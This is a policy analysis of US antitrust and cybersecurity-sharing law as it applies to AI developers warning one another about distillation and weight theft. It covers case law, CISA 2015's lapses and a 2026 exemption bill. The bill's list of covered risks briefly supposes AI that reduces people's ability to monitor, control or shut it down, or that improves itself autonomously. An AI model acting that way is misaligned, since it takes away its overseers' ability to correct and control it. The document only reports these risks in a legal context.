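Sharing could also spread mistakes. Toner warned that many measures against distillation would probably flag legitimate activity too. Suppose developers A and B have the same million customers, 1,000 of whom are distillers. A's test catches 90% of the distillers but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, so A flags 900 distillers and 999 innocent customers. If B blocked everyone on A's list, those 999 could lose access to both companies' models.

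The result is much better if each developer blocks only the customers that both tests flag. If the two tests make unrelated mistakes, the developers still catch most of the distillers and wrongly block about one innocent customer:

1,000 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 810

999,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 1

Real mistakes would overlap more than this. For example, a research group that runs the same very large test on every leading model would look suspicious to both developers. So before B closes an account that A has flagged, it should check its own logs and perhaps ask the customer to explain.

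### What carries over to the theft of weights

Some of this experience would help developers warn one another about attacks on model weights. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the Forum's channel has now carried information about hostile companies as well as jailbreaks. Anthropic's use of its partners' evidence suggests that victims can identify an attacker with more confidence when they compare evidence. Some of the technical information may also be relevant to both distillation and weight theft, since IPIDEA's users included people hiding other kinds of attack. An IP address that one developer found while investigating distillation could match one used by an intruder in another developer's network.

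But the staff who look for distillation examine customers' accounts and prompts, while a different team protects the company's internal network. Months of exchanging data on distillers may therefore not put the people who would handle a break-in in contact with one another.

Distillation continues for months, so even a late warning can be useful. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Blocking a distiller partway through a campaign stops it from collecting more outputs. But once a thief has copied a model's weights, the developer can't undo any of the theft by closing the route the thief used.

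Silence about distillation is also easier to notice. If the same reseller sends requests to A and B every day, B will soon wonder why A never mentions it. Information about distillation would therefore suit a regular exchange, which could support rarer warnings about weights.

A distiller's requests pass through the developer's own systems, which record them, so evidence of a campaign exists even if it is hard to distinguish from ordinary customers' activity. An intruder stealing weights will try to avoid leaving records and may delete any that remain, so the victim may have nothing to share until long after the theft.

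Reporting distillation and reporting a theft of weights differ most in how they affect the company that makes the report. A developer that reports distillation shows that competitors consider its model worth copying, and it may win support for policies it wants, as Anthropic hoped to do with export controls. If its weights were stolen, it would have to admit that its security had failed. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had also all gone public about distillation before Bloomberg reported their cooperation, so they had little left to hide from one another. The April case is therefore only weak evidence that the same companies would tell each other about a theft.

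In some respects, a warning about an intruder should be easier to send than one about copying through outputs. The address of an attacker's server usually reveals nothing about A's customers, and B can block it without turning away a customer. Lawyers may also be more comfortable with sharing it, because Congress wrote the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 with conventional cyberattacks in mind.

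## What antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other

American antitrust law allows rival developers to warn each other about an intruder, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expressly protects most of these warnings. Courts are much harsher on agreements about how rivals will do business, such as which customers they will refuse or when they will release a model. Lawyers worry about warnings partly because they can be hard to separate from such agreements during an attack, and partly because the 2015 law keeps expiring.

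### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. A company can't break section 1 on its own, because a violation requires an agreement, though not a written one.

A violation is a felony. Collins's *Antitrust Law* gives the maximum fine as $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for anyone else. Private parties who say a violation has cost them money can also sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001), and those who win can normally collect three times their losses.

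Courts judge agreements by one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain kinds outright, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up a market. According to FindLaw's *Executive Summary Of The Antitrust Laws*, companies can't defend such an agreement by showing that its effect was slight, that their market share was small or that their motives were good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, examining the agreement's effect on competition and weighing the harm against the benefits.

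The benefits used to justify an agreement between competitors have to be benefits to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a rule that stopped members of the National Society of Professional Engineers from bidding against one another on price. Professional bodies have often defended such bans by pointing to public benefits, as Lumen Learning notes, and the engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was bad. It would reject the same defence from AI developers that agreed to compete less for the sake of safety.

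### What made an exchange of information unlawful

Courts usually judge exchanges of information between competitors under the rule of reason, because telling a rival something is not in itself an agreement to fix prices. The main cases concern the lumber, cement and cardboard box industries.

In *American Column and Lumber* (1921), hardwood producers sent their association detailed reports on sales, prices, stocks and expected production. The association circulated the figures along with warnings against producing too much. The Supreme Court held that this was a scheme to restrict output and raise prices. Justices Holmes and Brandeis dissented, and Brandeis wrote that the Sherman Act doesn't require companies to compete "blindly" (quoted in a law review note, *Antitrust Implications of the Exchange of Price Information Among Competitors*). Enforcers remained suspicious of such exchanges.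 *Price Reporting by Trade Associations* (Kern, 1955) cites a survey of 125 federal cases against trade associations from the late 1930s, of which 85 were for price fixing. The circulation of prices was involved in 32 of those 85.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed cement manufacturers to exchange information about their customers. Builders could reserve cement for a particular job at a fixed price, and some reserved the full amount from each of several manufacturers, then took more than the job needed when prices rose. The manufacturers compared their contracts to catch these builders, and also circulated lists of customers who were behind on their payments. The lower court had found that the exchange tended to limit production and make prices uniform. The Supreme Court reversed because the manufacturers were protecting themselves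 against fraud and the government had not shown that they had agreed on how to treat the customers on the lists.

In *United States v. Container Corp* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against cardboard box makers that had exchanged price information without agreeing on a price. The companies shipped about 90% of the boxes made in the south-eastern United States. When a competitor asked, each would reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer, and expected the same in return. The Court held that these exchanges had stabilised prices and weakened competition in a market where the boxes were interchangeable, the companies competed on price, and buyers needed about the same number of boxes whatever they cost. It contrasted these reports on identified customers with statistics on the average cost to all members of a trade association. In *United States v. Container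 Corp. of America, et al* (1970), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina then banned exchanges of that kind if they were meant to stabilise prices or had that effect.

In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information between competitors don't always harm competition and can strengthen it. The main factors in judging an exchange are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information.

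The structure of the industry counts against frontier AI developers because there are few of them, as there were few box makers, and they would expect warnings in return for their own. But the nature of the information counts heavily in their favour. In the unlawful exchanges, companies learned about one another's prices, sales and production, which they could use to compete less. An attacker's server address would not help one developer match another's prices.

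### The 2014 statement

By 2014, some companies were reluctant to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them it might raise antitrust problems. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, replied in their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* that they did not believe antitrust was, or should be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

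They gave three reasons. Companies almost always share this information to protect their networks, which counts as a valuable purpose under the rule of reason. The information is usually technical, such as the digital fingerprint of a malicious program, and very different from prices or business plans. It also covers a limited range of subjects, so sharing it is unlikely to help companies raise prices or reduce output, quality or innovation.

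In their policy statement on sharing cybersecurity information, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department relied on a letter the department had sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute, a non-profit that serves energy companies. The institute planned to let those companies exchange security advice and, eventually, information about attacks in progress. The department did not intend to sue, and thought the exchange could even help competition by making security cheaper. The institute had ruled out discussing prices, purchasing or future products, and making recommendations for or against a particular supplier's products, according to Venable's *FTC and DOJ Issue Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing Cybersecurity Information* (2014).

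That last restriction matters when two developers share a compromised supplier. The energy companies could still tell one another how specific equipment had performed in security tests, so A should be able to tell B that a certain version of a software library contains malicious code. If A urged B to stop buying from the supplier, it would go further than the institute's plan allowed. In a 1998 letter about the Year 2000 computer problem, the department warned that it would object if companies used joint repair work as cover for agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

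The statement describes how two agencies would think about a case, and it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state enforcers. Venable pointed out that it provides no safe harbour for a company that reveals sensitive business information by mistake. The statement also draws heavily on general guidelines for competitors that the agencies withdrew in December 2024.

### The 2015 sharing law, clause by clause

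Congress went further in December 2015. The central permission, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets one company share a "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" with another for a "cybersecurity purpose", even if another law would otherwise forbid it. The companies don't have to go through the government. What the permission covers depends mostly on how these terms are defined, and the definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024).

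| Term | Meaning, in brief | Example in an attack on A's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity threat | An action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised effort to harm its security, availability, confidentiality or integrity, or that of the information in it | An intruder moves towards the servers that hold the weights |
| Cyber threat indicator | Information needed to describe or identify such things as a security flaw, a way of exploiting it, an attacker's remote control of a system or the harm done | The attacker's server address and an account of how the attacker got in |
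| Defensive measure | Something applied to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat | A rule that searches a network for the malicious file |
| Cybersecurity purpose | Protecting an information system, or the information in it, from a threat or flaw | Helping B keep the same intruder out |

The term "cyber threat indicator" covers much more than indicators of compromise. It includes an attacker's methods and "any other attribute" of a threat, if no other law forbids disclosing that attribute. It also includes a description of the information an attacker stole, so Congress has provided for companies to share at least some notices of theft as well as warnings of threats.

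The definition of a threat covers most ways of stealing model weights. An employee who copies the file without permission is acting on an information system, just as an outside hacker is. The definition less clearly covers someone carrying a disk out of a data centre, because that theft may not have happened "on or through" a system. A developer warning a rival about such a theft would have to rely more on ordinary antitrust law.

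The antitrust exemption applies when two or more private companies exchange indicators or defensive measures, or help each other prevent, investigate or mitigate a threat. It therefore covers practical help as well as messages, so one company's investigators could help another's search a network for the same intruder. A definition elsewhere in the U.S. Code extends the exemption to state antitrust laws that are consistent with the federal ones. The U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* also requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the law's rules.

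Those rules are not demanding. Before sending an indicator, A must remove any personal information it knows is unrelated to the threat. Both companies must protect the indicator from unauthorised access. B must obey any lawful restriction A puts on the indicator's use, so if A limits a message to B's security team, B is bound by statute as well as by the customs of the security profession.

Congress excluded some conduct from the protection of the 2015 law: price-fixing, dividing up a market, monopolising, boycotting, and exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning". The 2015 law does not itself make such conduct illegal, and a court would judge it under ordinary antitrust rules.

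The law also creates no duty to share an indicator, warn anyone or act on a warning, and a company that chooses not to take part incurs no liability under it. A company that sends warnings to a rival does not gain a right to receive the rival's warnings.

### Breaches of consumer terms

The definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer licence or consumer terms of service. Without this exclusion, a company might treat a customer who shares a streaming password as a cyberattacker.

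The exclusion for breaches of consumer contracts doesn't affect warnings about intruders. Someone who steals a login or exploits a software flaw to reach model weights is doing much more than breaking a consumer contract. A researcher who copies the weights may be breaching an employment contract, which isn't a consumer contract.

Adversarial distillation is a harder case because the copier is often a paying customer. Developers could argue that large buyers use their models under business terms, not consumer terms. They could also argue that the campaigns Anthropic described did not "solely" involve a breach of terms, since the copiers also opened thousands of fraudulent accounts and hid their locations.

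Even if a court accepted both points, the developers would still have to show a threat to the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its information. A distiller receives the answers that the service exists to provide and does not take the weights. Developers would have a better argument if the distiller had tricked a model into revealing reasoning that its developer keeps hidden, or had used someone else's login. Evidence about distillers also tends to consist of account details, which could amount to a customer list. These doubts help explain why the Frontier Model Forum has approached distillation cautiously, as its director told Congress.

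### A law that expires on 11 December

As of early December 2026, the 2015 sharing law is in force only until 11 December unless Congress extends it. Congress wrote it to last ten years and has used short extensions to keep it in force since that term ended.

CISA 2015 first lapsed on 1 October 2025. A spending bill revived it on 12 November and extended it to 30 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal of CISA 2015*, 2025). That date passed before the president signed the next extension on 3 February, which ran to 30 September 2026 and applied retroactively from the original expiry date (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*). The House approved another stopgap in September (Defense One, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), and by November it was keeping the protections in place until 11 December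 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

A dispute over the US cybersecurity agency is complicating a longer renewal of the information sharing law. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year extension in the annual defence bill. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported that the House version contained one and the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't support a long extension without new limits on the agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. The Trump administration wants a simple renewal.

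The exemption could lapse during an attack. Suppose A finds an intruder on 10 December and sends B the attacker's server address that day. By 13 December, A has traced the intruder's movement towards its weights and wants to send a fuller account. Unless Congress has acted by then, the exemption would cover the first message but not the second. Congress might later restore the protection retroactively, as it did in February, but A's lawyers couldn't count on that when deciding whether to send the fuller account.

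Without the 2015 law, the warning would probably still be legal. Ordinary antitrust law allowed most sharing of this kind before 2015, and even supporters of a new exemption, writing in Just Security, accept that the 2015 law may have clarified the limits more than it changed them. The companies would lose certainty and the right to have a lawsuit promptly dismissed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) warns that the law's lapses make it hard for companies to plan around it.

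### Five messages

Antitrust risk may be lowest for warnings about an intrusion and highest for agreements about customers and releases. To test this, the table rates five things that A might tell or propose to B. The ratings are judgments, because no court has ruled on such messages between AI developers.

| A's message to B | Does the 2015 law protect it? | Likely view under ordinary antitrust law | Risk |
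|---|---|---|---|
| "The intruder used this network address." | Yes | Technical, with no bearing on price or output | Very low |
| "The intruder got in this way." | Yes, unless it includes business plans | Much the same | Very low |
| "Someone has stolen the weights of this model." | Usually, if the aim is to protect computer systems | Lawful unless it becomes a way to coordinate business | Low |
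| "Let's both cut off these customers." | Probably not, because the law doesn't permit boycotts | A possible group boycott | High |
| "Let's both delay our next release." | No | A restriction on output, perhaps illegal per se | Very high |

The network address is the easiest case because the agencies used the source address of an attack as an example of information that companies can safely share, and B can use it only to protect itself.

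An account of the attacker's method is almost as safe, but it's longer and leaves more room for mistakes. Suppose A writes that the intruder came in through a data centre due to open in March, and that A has postponed a model launch while it rebuilds the servers. B has learned about A's capacity and release schedule. A can remove both facts without making the warning less useful. Likewise, if the stolen files include price lists, A can say that the intruder copied commercial documents without giving the prices. Cooley advises that, before they start sharing, companies write internal rules for leaving out such information.

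A notice that someone has stolen A's weights is sensitive mostly for commercial reasons. If the stolen model is good at hacking and A wants B to repair its own systems, the notice describes exfiltrated information and has a cybersecurity purpose. That purpose is less clear if the main danger is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. A would then be trying to protect people, and the law's definition of a cybersecurity purpose covers only the protection of information systems and the information in them. Ordinary antitrust law would still be unlikely to stop A, because learning of the danger would not obviously help a rival raise prices.

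A developer's warning to rivals could raise antitrust problems if the stolen model has not yet been released, because the model's name, abilities and launch date are all information about the developer's future plans. The developer can usually describe what the thief can now do without disclosing the planned launch date.

Antitrust law is also a poor reason for a developer not to notify hospitals, banks or the people who maintain widely used software. Most of them don't compete with the developer, so notifying them isn't an exchange between competitors. Lawyers might advise the developer to tell its rivals nothing, but that advice wouldn't justify keeping the news from downstream defenders.

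A plan to block customers goes beyond exchanging facts, because the companies also agree on what to do about them. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled on a similar plan by the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress designers who had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The Court held that the boycott was illegal and that the copiers' wrongdoing did not justify it. American AI developers that agreed to refuse service to companies suspected of distillation would be making an argument similar to the designers'.

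Courts do not treat every joint refusal to deal as illegal per se, and the developers might defend a narrow agreement to disconnect a server that was attacking both of them. The server's owner would have a hard time claiming to be the victim of a boycott. But the 2015 law doesn't define "boycotting", so A would do better to follow the cement manufacturers' example. It can tell B what it knows about a fraudulent account, and B can decide alone whether to close its own account for the same customer. If the fraud is obvious, B will often close the account without any agreement.

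An agreement to delay a release carries the most antitrust risk of the five because it restricts output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme in which developers tell one another when a model fails a safety threshold, then all stop developing that type of model until they have reduced the risk. Felstead thinks this might be the most useful safety measure available, yet a court could easily see it as the kind of restriction the Sherman Act was meant to prevent. Supporters of a new exemption, writing in Just Security, think a coordinated delay could be illegal per se, and that safety arguments are weak even under the rule of reason.

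B can delay its own model for any reason. If it hears that a thief has A's weights and decides by itself to wait, it has made no agreement. But if A adds that it will hold back its next model provided that others do the same, B may find it hard to prove that its own delay was not an acceptance. Felstead makes a similar distinction about OpenAI's charter, which promises that under certain conditions OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist the other project without that project's consent.

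The expected pattern therefore holds, except that the risk doesn't rise steadily through the five messages. It is low for all three reports of what has happened, then jumps when the companies make commitments about what they will sell and to whom. A developer also can't rely on the label "threat warning", because adding one sentence about a postponed launch could make a harmless message riskier.

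### Whether the law already covers AI risks

Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that the 2015 law already covers the sharing of relevant research between frontier developers, but would prefer Congress to say so expressly. Schnabel and Crane disagree, arguing in Just Security that the law was designed for traditional cybersecurity and "does not cover the current set of risks".

Much of the disagreement disappears when each risk is considered separately. Schnabel and Crane are mainly concerned with distillation, AI systems that could help make weapons, and agreements to delay releases, none of which the 2015 law clearly covers. But stealing weights is a conventional cyberattack, even if the target is unusual, and the law's definitions don't depend on what kind of file the thief wants. Felstead's reading is therefore the better one for warnings about weight theft.

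Of the three categories in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the law would probably cover most "threats," meaning attempts to access or manipulate a frontier model without permission. It probably wouldn't cover most "capabilities of concern." A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen, for example, endangers the public but isn't an attack on an information system.

The law covers warnings about some vulnerabilities more clearly than others. Secretly altering a model's training data damages the integrity of information on a system, so a warning about the method should qualify. Warnings about jailbreaks are less certain to qualify. The law protects the sharing of ways to defeat a "security control", which it defines as something that protects a system or its information. A jailbreak that makes an AI agent hand over private files defeats such a control, but one that gets a chatbot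 to explain how to build a bomb defeats a safeguard for the public and may leave the developer's system working as before.

Sharing that the law doesn't protect may still be legal. Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. His argument fits the older cases, in which companies got into trouble mainly over prices and output.

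### Warnings that cross borders

The American exemption doesn't apply to the competition laws of the European Union or the United Kingdom, which could matter if OpenAI wanted to warn Mistral in Paris. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty and Chapter I of Britain's Competition Act 1998 prohibit agreements and informal coordination that have the object or effect of restricting competition. An agreement with a harmful object, such as price fixing, resembles a per se violation, while authorities have to examine the effects of most others. European law can be stricter about conversations. One meeting at which rivals discuss their commercial plans may be enough to break the law, and a company that only listens may have to prove that it didn't use what it heard. A technical warning should be safe under both systems, because it doesn't reduce uncertainty about how a rival will compete. The EU's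 NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires member states to ensure that companies can voluntarily exchange indicators of compromise, attack methods and near misses, but it contains no general exemption from competition law like the one Congress passed. A joint refusal to serve customers or an agreed delay would be no safer in Europe than in the United States.

### Why a company's lawyers may still refuse

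A lawyer who approves a warning exposes the company to a small risk, while refusing carries almost none. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 makes this worse because it protects companies that stay silent as well as those that share. If the attacker later steals another developer's weights, nobody can sue the silent company under that law for failing to warn.

The lawyer also has to decide quickly, with incomplete facts. Venable warned in 2014 that it could be hard to tell in real time whether information related only to cybersecurity. At hour 6 of an attack, A may not know whether the strange traffic on its network comes from a thief, a badly configured program or a customer breaking the terms of service. The exemption covers suspected threats, but a cautious lawyer may prefer to wait for better evidence, and by then the warning may be too late.

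A lawful call between competitors can still look suspicious later. Suppose A and B both raise their prices two months after their security teams spoke every day for a week. A customer that suspects price fixing will argue that the calls gave the companies a chance to arrange it, and will demand to see the messages. A and B might win the case but still spend years and a great deal of money on it. The law requires courts to dismiss suits over protected sharing promptly, but the customer would claim to be suing over price fixing instead.

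Some of the lawyers' reasons have nothing to do with antitrust. When a company's lawyers direct an investigation, legal privilege may let it keep the findings out of later lawsuits. Sending those findings to a rival could forfeit the privilege. The 2015 law prevents this when a company shares indicators with the federal government, but has no matching clause for sharing between companies. It also leaves existing contracts in force, so A might need a supplier's permission before revealing details it had promised to keep confidential.

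It's hard to know how many useful warnings lawyers have stopped. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame antitrust worries in off-the-record discussions. It also quotes a 2024 prediction by the Institute for Law & AI that cautious in-house lawyers would block most contact between ordinary staff at rival companies. But employees may be repeating what their lawyers told them, and managers who don't want to help a competitor may use antitrust as an excuse. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed its sharing agreement, so their lawyers have accepted at least some sharing.

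Companies can deal with much of the antitrust risk before an attack. Venable recommends keeping the employees who receive rivals' security information apart from those who decide on prices and output. At an AI developer, the second group would also include the people who set release dates. The separation is easy to maintain when the information is a list of server addresses, but harder when it is news of a stolen model, which a chief executive may need to hear.

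Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a letter like the one it gave the energy companies in 2000. Such reviews often take months, too long to help during an attack, but a single approval could cover a permanent channel for warnings. The department could approve what information is shared, who receives it and which subjects are off limits. The letter wouldn't expire on 11 December, though it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.

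## The dispute over a new antitrust exemption

An antitrust exemption is a statutory provision that shields specified conduct between competitors from antitrust liability. The 2015 sharing law contains one that covers most warnings about intruders. In July 2026, members of Congress proposed a wider exemption for AI that would protect both exchanges of information and agreements to slow development. Public debate since then has been almost entirely about slowing down.

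### The guidelines that the agencies withdrew

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines did not address AI specifically, but they gave companies some idea of how enforcers would judge a joint project. Just Security argues that the withdrawal has made AI developers' lawyers even more uncertain. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public what a replacement should contain.

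Several of the replies urged the agencies to explain what AI developers may do together about security. These replies came from RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the Law Reform Institute, and from individual scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Mercatus Center. The agencies could include this explanation in new general guidelines or issue it separately, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

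They had done neither by the time of a Just Security article written after 23 July. In September a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Antitrust experts were still calling for guidance in mid-November, and there was no sign of it by early December.

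A developer that wants to warn a rival about an intruder can still cite the 2014 statement. The lack of new guidance matters more for subjects where that statement is little help, such as distillation or a model's dangerous abilities.

### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July, U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The House companion bill of the same name has six Republican and three Democratic sponsors and went to the Judiciary Committee.

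The Senate bill would protect two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", and they could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk. The bill lists six covered risks:

1. China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity that one of them owns, controls or directs, steals, distils, weaponises, develops or deploys AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
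2. AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
3. AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
4. AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
5. AI improves itself or other AI autonomously, creating a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
6. AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above, or that serves one of the four countries.

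A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with one of these risks. The bill allows other motives only if they account for an insubstantial part of what the company did.

The recipient of a warning would also have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. These requirements apply only to the recipient, so the sender would keep its protection even if the recipient was careless. But the bill wouldn't protect a start-up that received a warning without having set up such controls.

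Before a coordinated delay, the companies would have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division a written notice that names the risk and describes the restriction. They wouldn't have to wait for an answer, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public. The attorney general could ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. A court could also stop a sincere effort that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, for example because a joint delay kept a useful defensive model away from hospitals.

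### What the bill would add to a warning about weights

A warning about an attack on weights would fall under the clause on exchanging information, and the sixth risk is the most relevant. The bill defines unauthorised access to include "extraction or copying of model weights", which the 2015 law does not mention.

However, the bill would require A to show more about the attack than the 2015 law does. A would have to connect the intruder to one of the four countries or show that the theft would create a substantial risk of one of the listed harms. At hour 6 of the earlier example, A doesn't know who the intruder is. If the model is good at hacking, A can rely on the second condition, since a thief could use the model as an offensive cyber weapon. If a criminal gang is after a model with no dangerous abilities, A may not be able to meet either condition.

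The table compares the two laws. Its entries are judgments based on their wording, as no court has applied either law to stolen weights.

| What A tells or proposes to B | 2015 sharing law | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown intruder has come close to the weights | Covered | Covered if the model would be dangerous in a thief's hands |
| How a gang stole a model with no dangerous abilities | Covered | Probably not covered |
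| How someone carried a disk of weights out of a data centre | Unclear | Covered if the model is dangerous or the thief works for a listed country |
| A stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
| Which accounts a distiller used | Doubtful | Covered on much the same conditions as theft |
| "Let's both delay our next release" | Not covered | Covered for a listed risk, after notice |

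The 2015 law's rule on prompt dismissal also gives better protection in court, since under the bill the company would have to prove its defence, perhaps after years of litigation. The bill's advantage is that it has no expiry date. It would leave the 2015 law in place, so A could rely on whichever suited the message. But the bill borrows its definitions of "antitrust laws" and "non-Federal entity" from the 2015 law, and if that law had lapsed, lawyers might argue about what the terms meant. Congress could avoid the problem by copying the full definitions into the bill.

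The bill keeps most of the 2015 law's exclusions, such as price-fixing and boycotts, but drops those for customer lists and future competitive planning. Dropping these would make it easier for A to admit the theft of an unreleased model, or to send B the details of a distiller's accounts. It would also make it easier to share commercial plans by presenting them as security information.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a response to distillation, but the first risk may cover less of it than they intended. It includes a private Chinese company only if the state owns, controls or directs the company. US agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, which falls short of directing it. A developer might therefore have to show that the copied abilities were dangerous.

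*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, acknowledges that existing laws already let companies share information about cyber threats. For an ordinary warning about an intruder, the bill would mainly make that permission permanent. It would make a much bigger difference for a notice that a dangerous model had been stolen, particularly if the danger was biological.

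### The attempt to use the defence bill

Schiff and Banks had already tried a faster route, filing amendment 6561 to the annual defence bill on 13 July. Congress treats that bill as essential, so it attracts unrelated proposals. The amendment, which appears after an unrelated item in the Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026), has nearly the same text as the bill they introduced ten days later, including the six risks, the burden of proof and the internal controls.

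The two texts differ most on delays. The amendment would have protected companies that exchanged information or assistance to coordinate a delay. The July bill also protects the agreement to delay. The amendment also left distillation out of its list of what a hostile country might do, although its definition of unauthorised access included it.

The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning that senators had not adopted it but could call it up later. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The exemption appears to have been removed later, since the headline mentions only that senators "sought" one. It's unclear whether the exemption they had secured was amendment 6561 or another version. No exemption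 had become law by mid-November, when antitrust experts were still debating whether Congress should create one.

### The call for a slowdown in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to slow AI development together and spend more effort on safety. He recognised that antitrust law might stand in the way, and wanted the government to mediate talks between the developers, or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

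Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Altman added that the companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting to reassure the public.

Three days later Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

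On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies illegally agreed, mostly through their leaders' public statements on 12 September, to slow down, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. As earlier evidence, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several leading developers described the competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked the government to support a global effort.

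The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption. They will have to show that the exchange of public statements amounted to an agreement, which may be difficult if each company remained free to carry on as before. The July bill would not have helped the defendants much, because it would have exempted any pact they made only if they had notified the Justice Department first.

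A waiver from the government might not have helped either, because it would not have stopped customers from suing.

The administration then sharpened its criticism. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. In business, a moat protects a company from competitors. Amodei had called the waiver narrow, and the disagreement over its scope is partly about what counts as a safety conversation. Allowing companies to discuss test results would be a small exception to antitrust law, but allowing them to discuss when to release their next models would be a large one.

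### The case for a statute

Supporters of a statute point first to competitive pressure. A developer that spends longer on safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a developer that restricts access to a dangerous model gains little if a rival releases a similar one. According to Just Security, a distiller may need only one American model to build its own. If three companies limit access and a fourth doesn't, the three accept the disadvantages of caution and gain almost nothing.

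Just Security cites an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Schnabel and Crane think developers could help restore some of that lead by releasing hacking-capable models to trusted partners first. They also want companies to be able to agree to give the government more time with unreleased models than the 30 days in a recent executive order. A company might not offer 90 days on its own, because its competitors could use the extra 60 to overtake it.

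The subscribers' lawsuit has strengthened the supporters' point that guidance from the agencies doesn't bind private plaintiffs. A statute could also help start-ups, which don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum and can't spend as much on legal advice.

The most persuasive supporter of an exemption for warnings about theft is Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, quotes Gandhi as saying that companies "lose the excuse for staying silent" once they can coordinate without legal risk. A statute would remove antitrust law as an obstacle, if it is one, and make it easier to see whether managers simply don't want to help a competitor.

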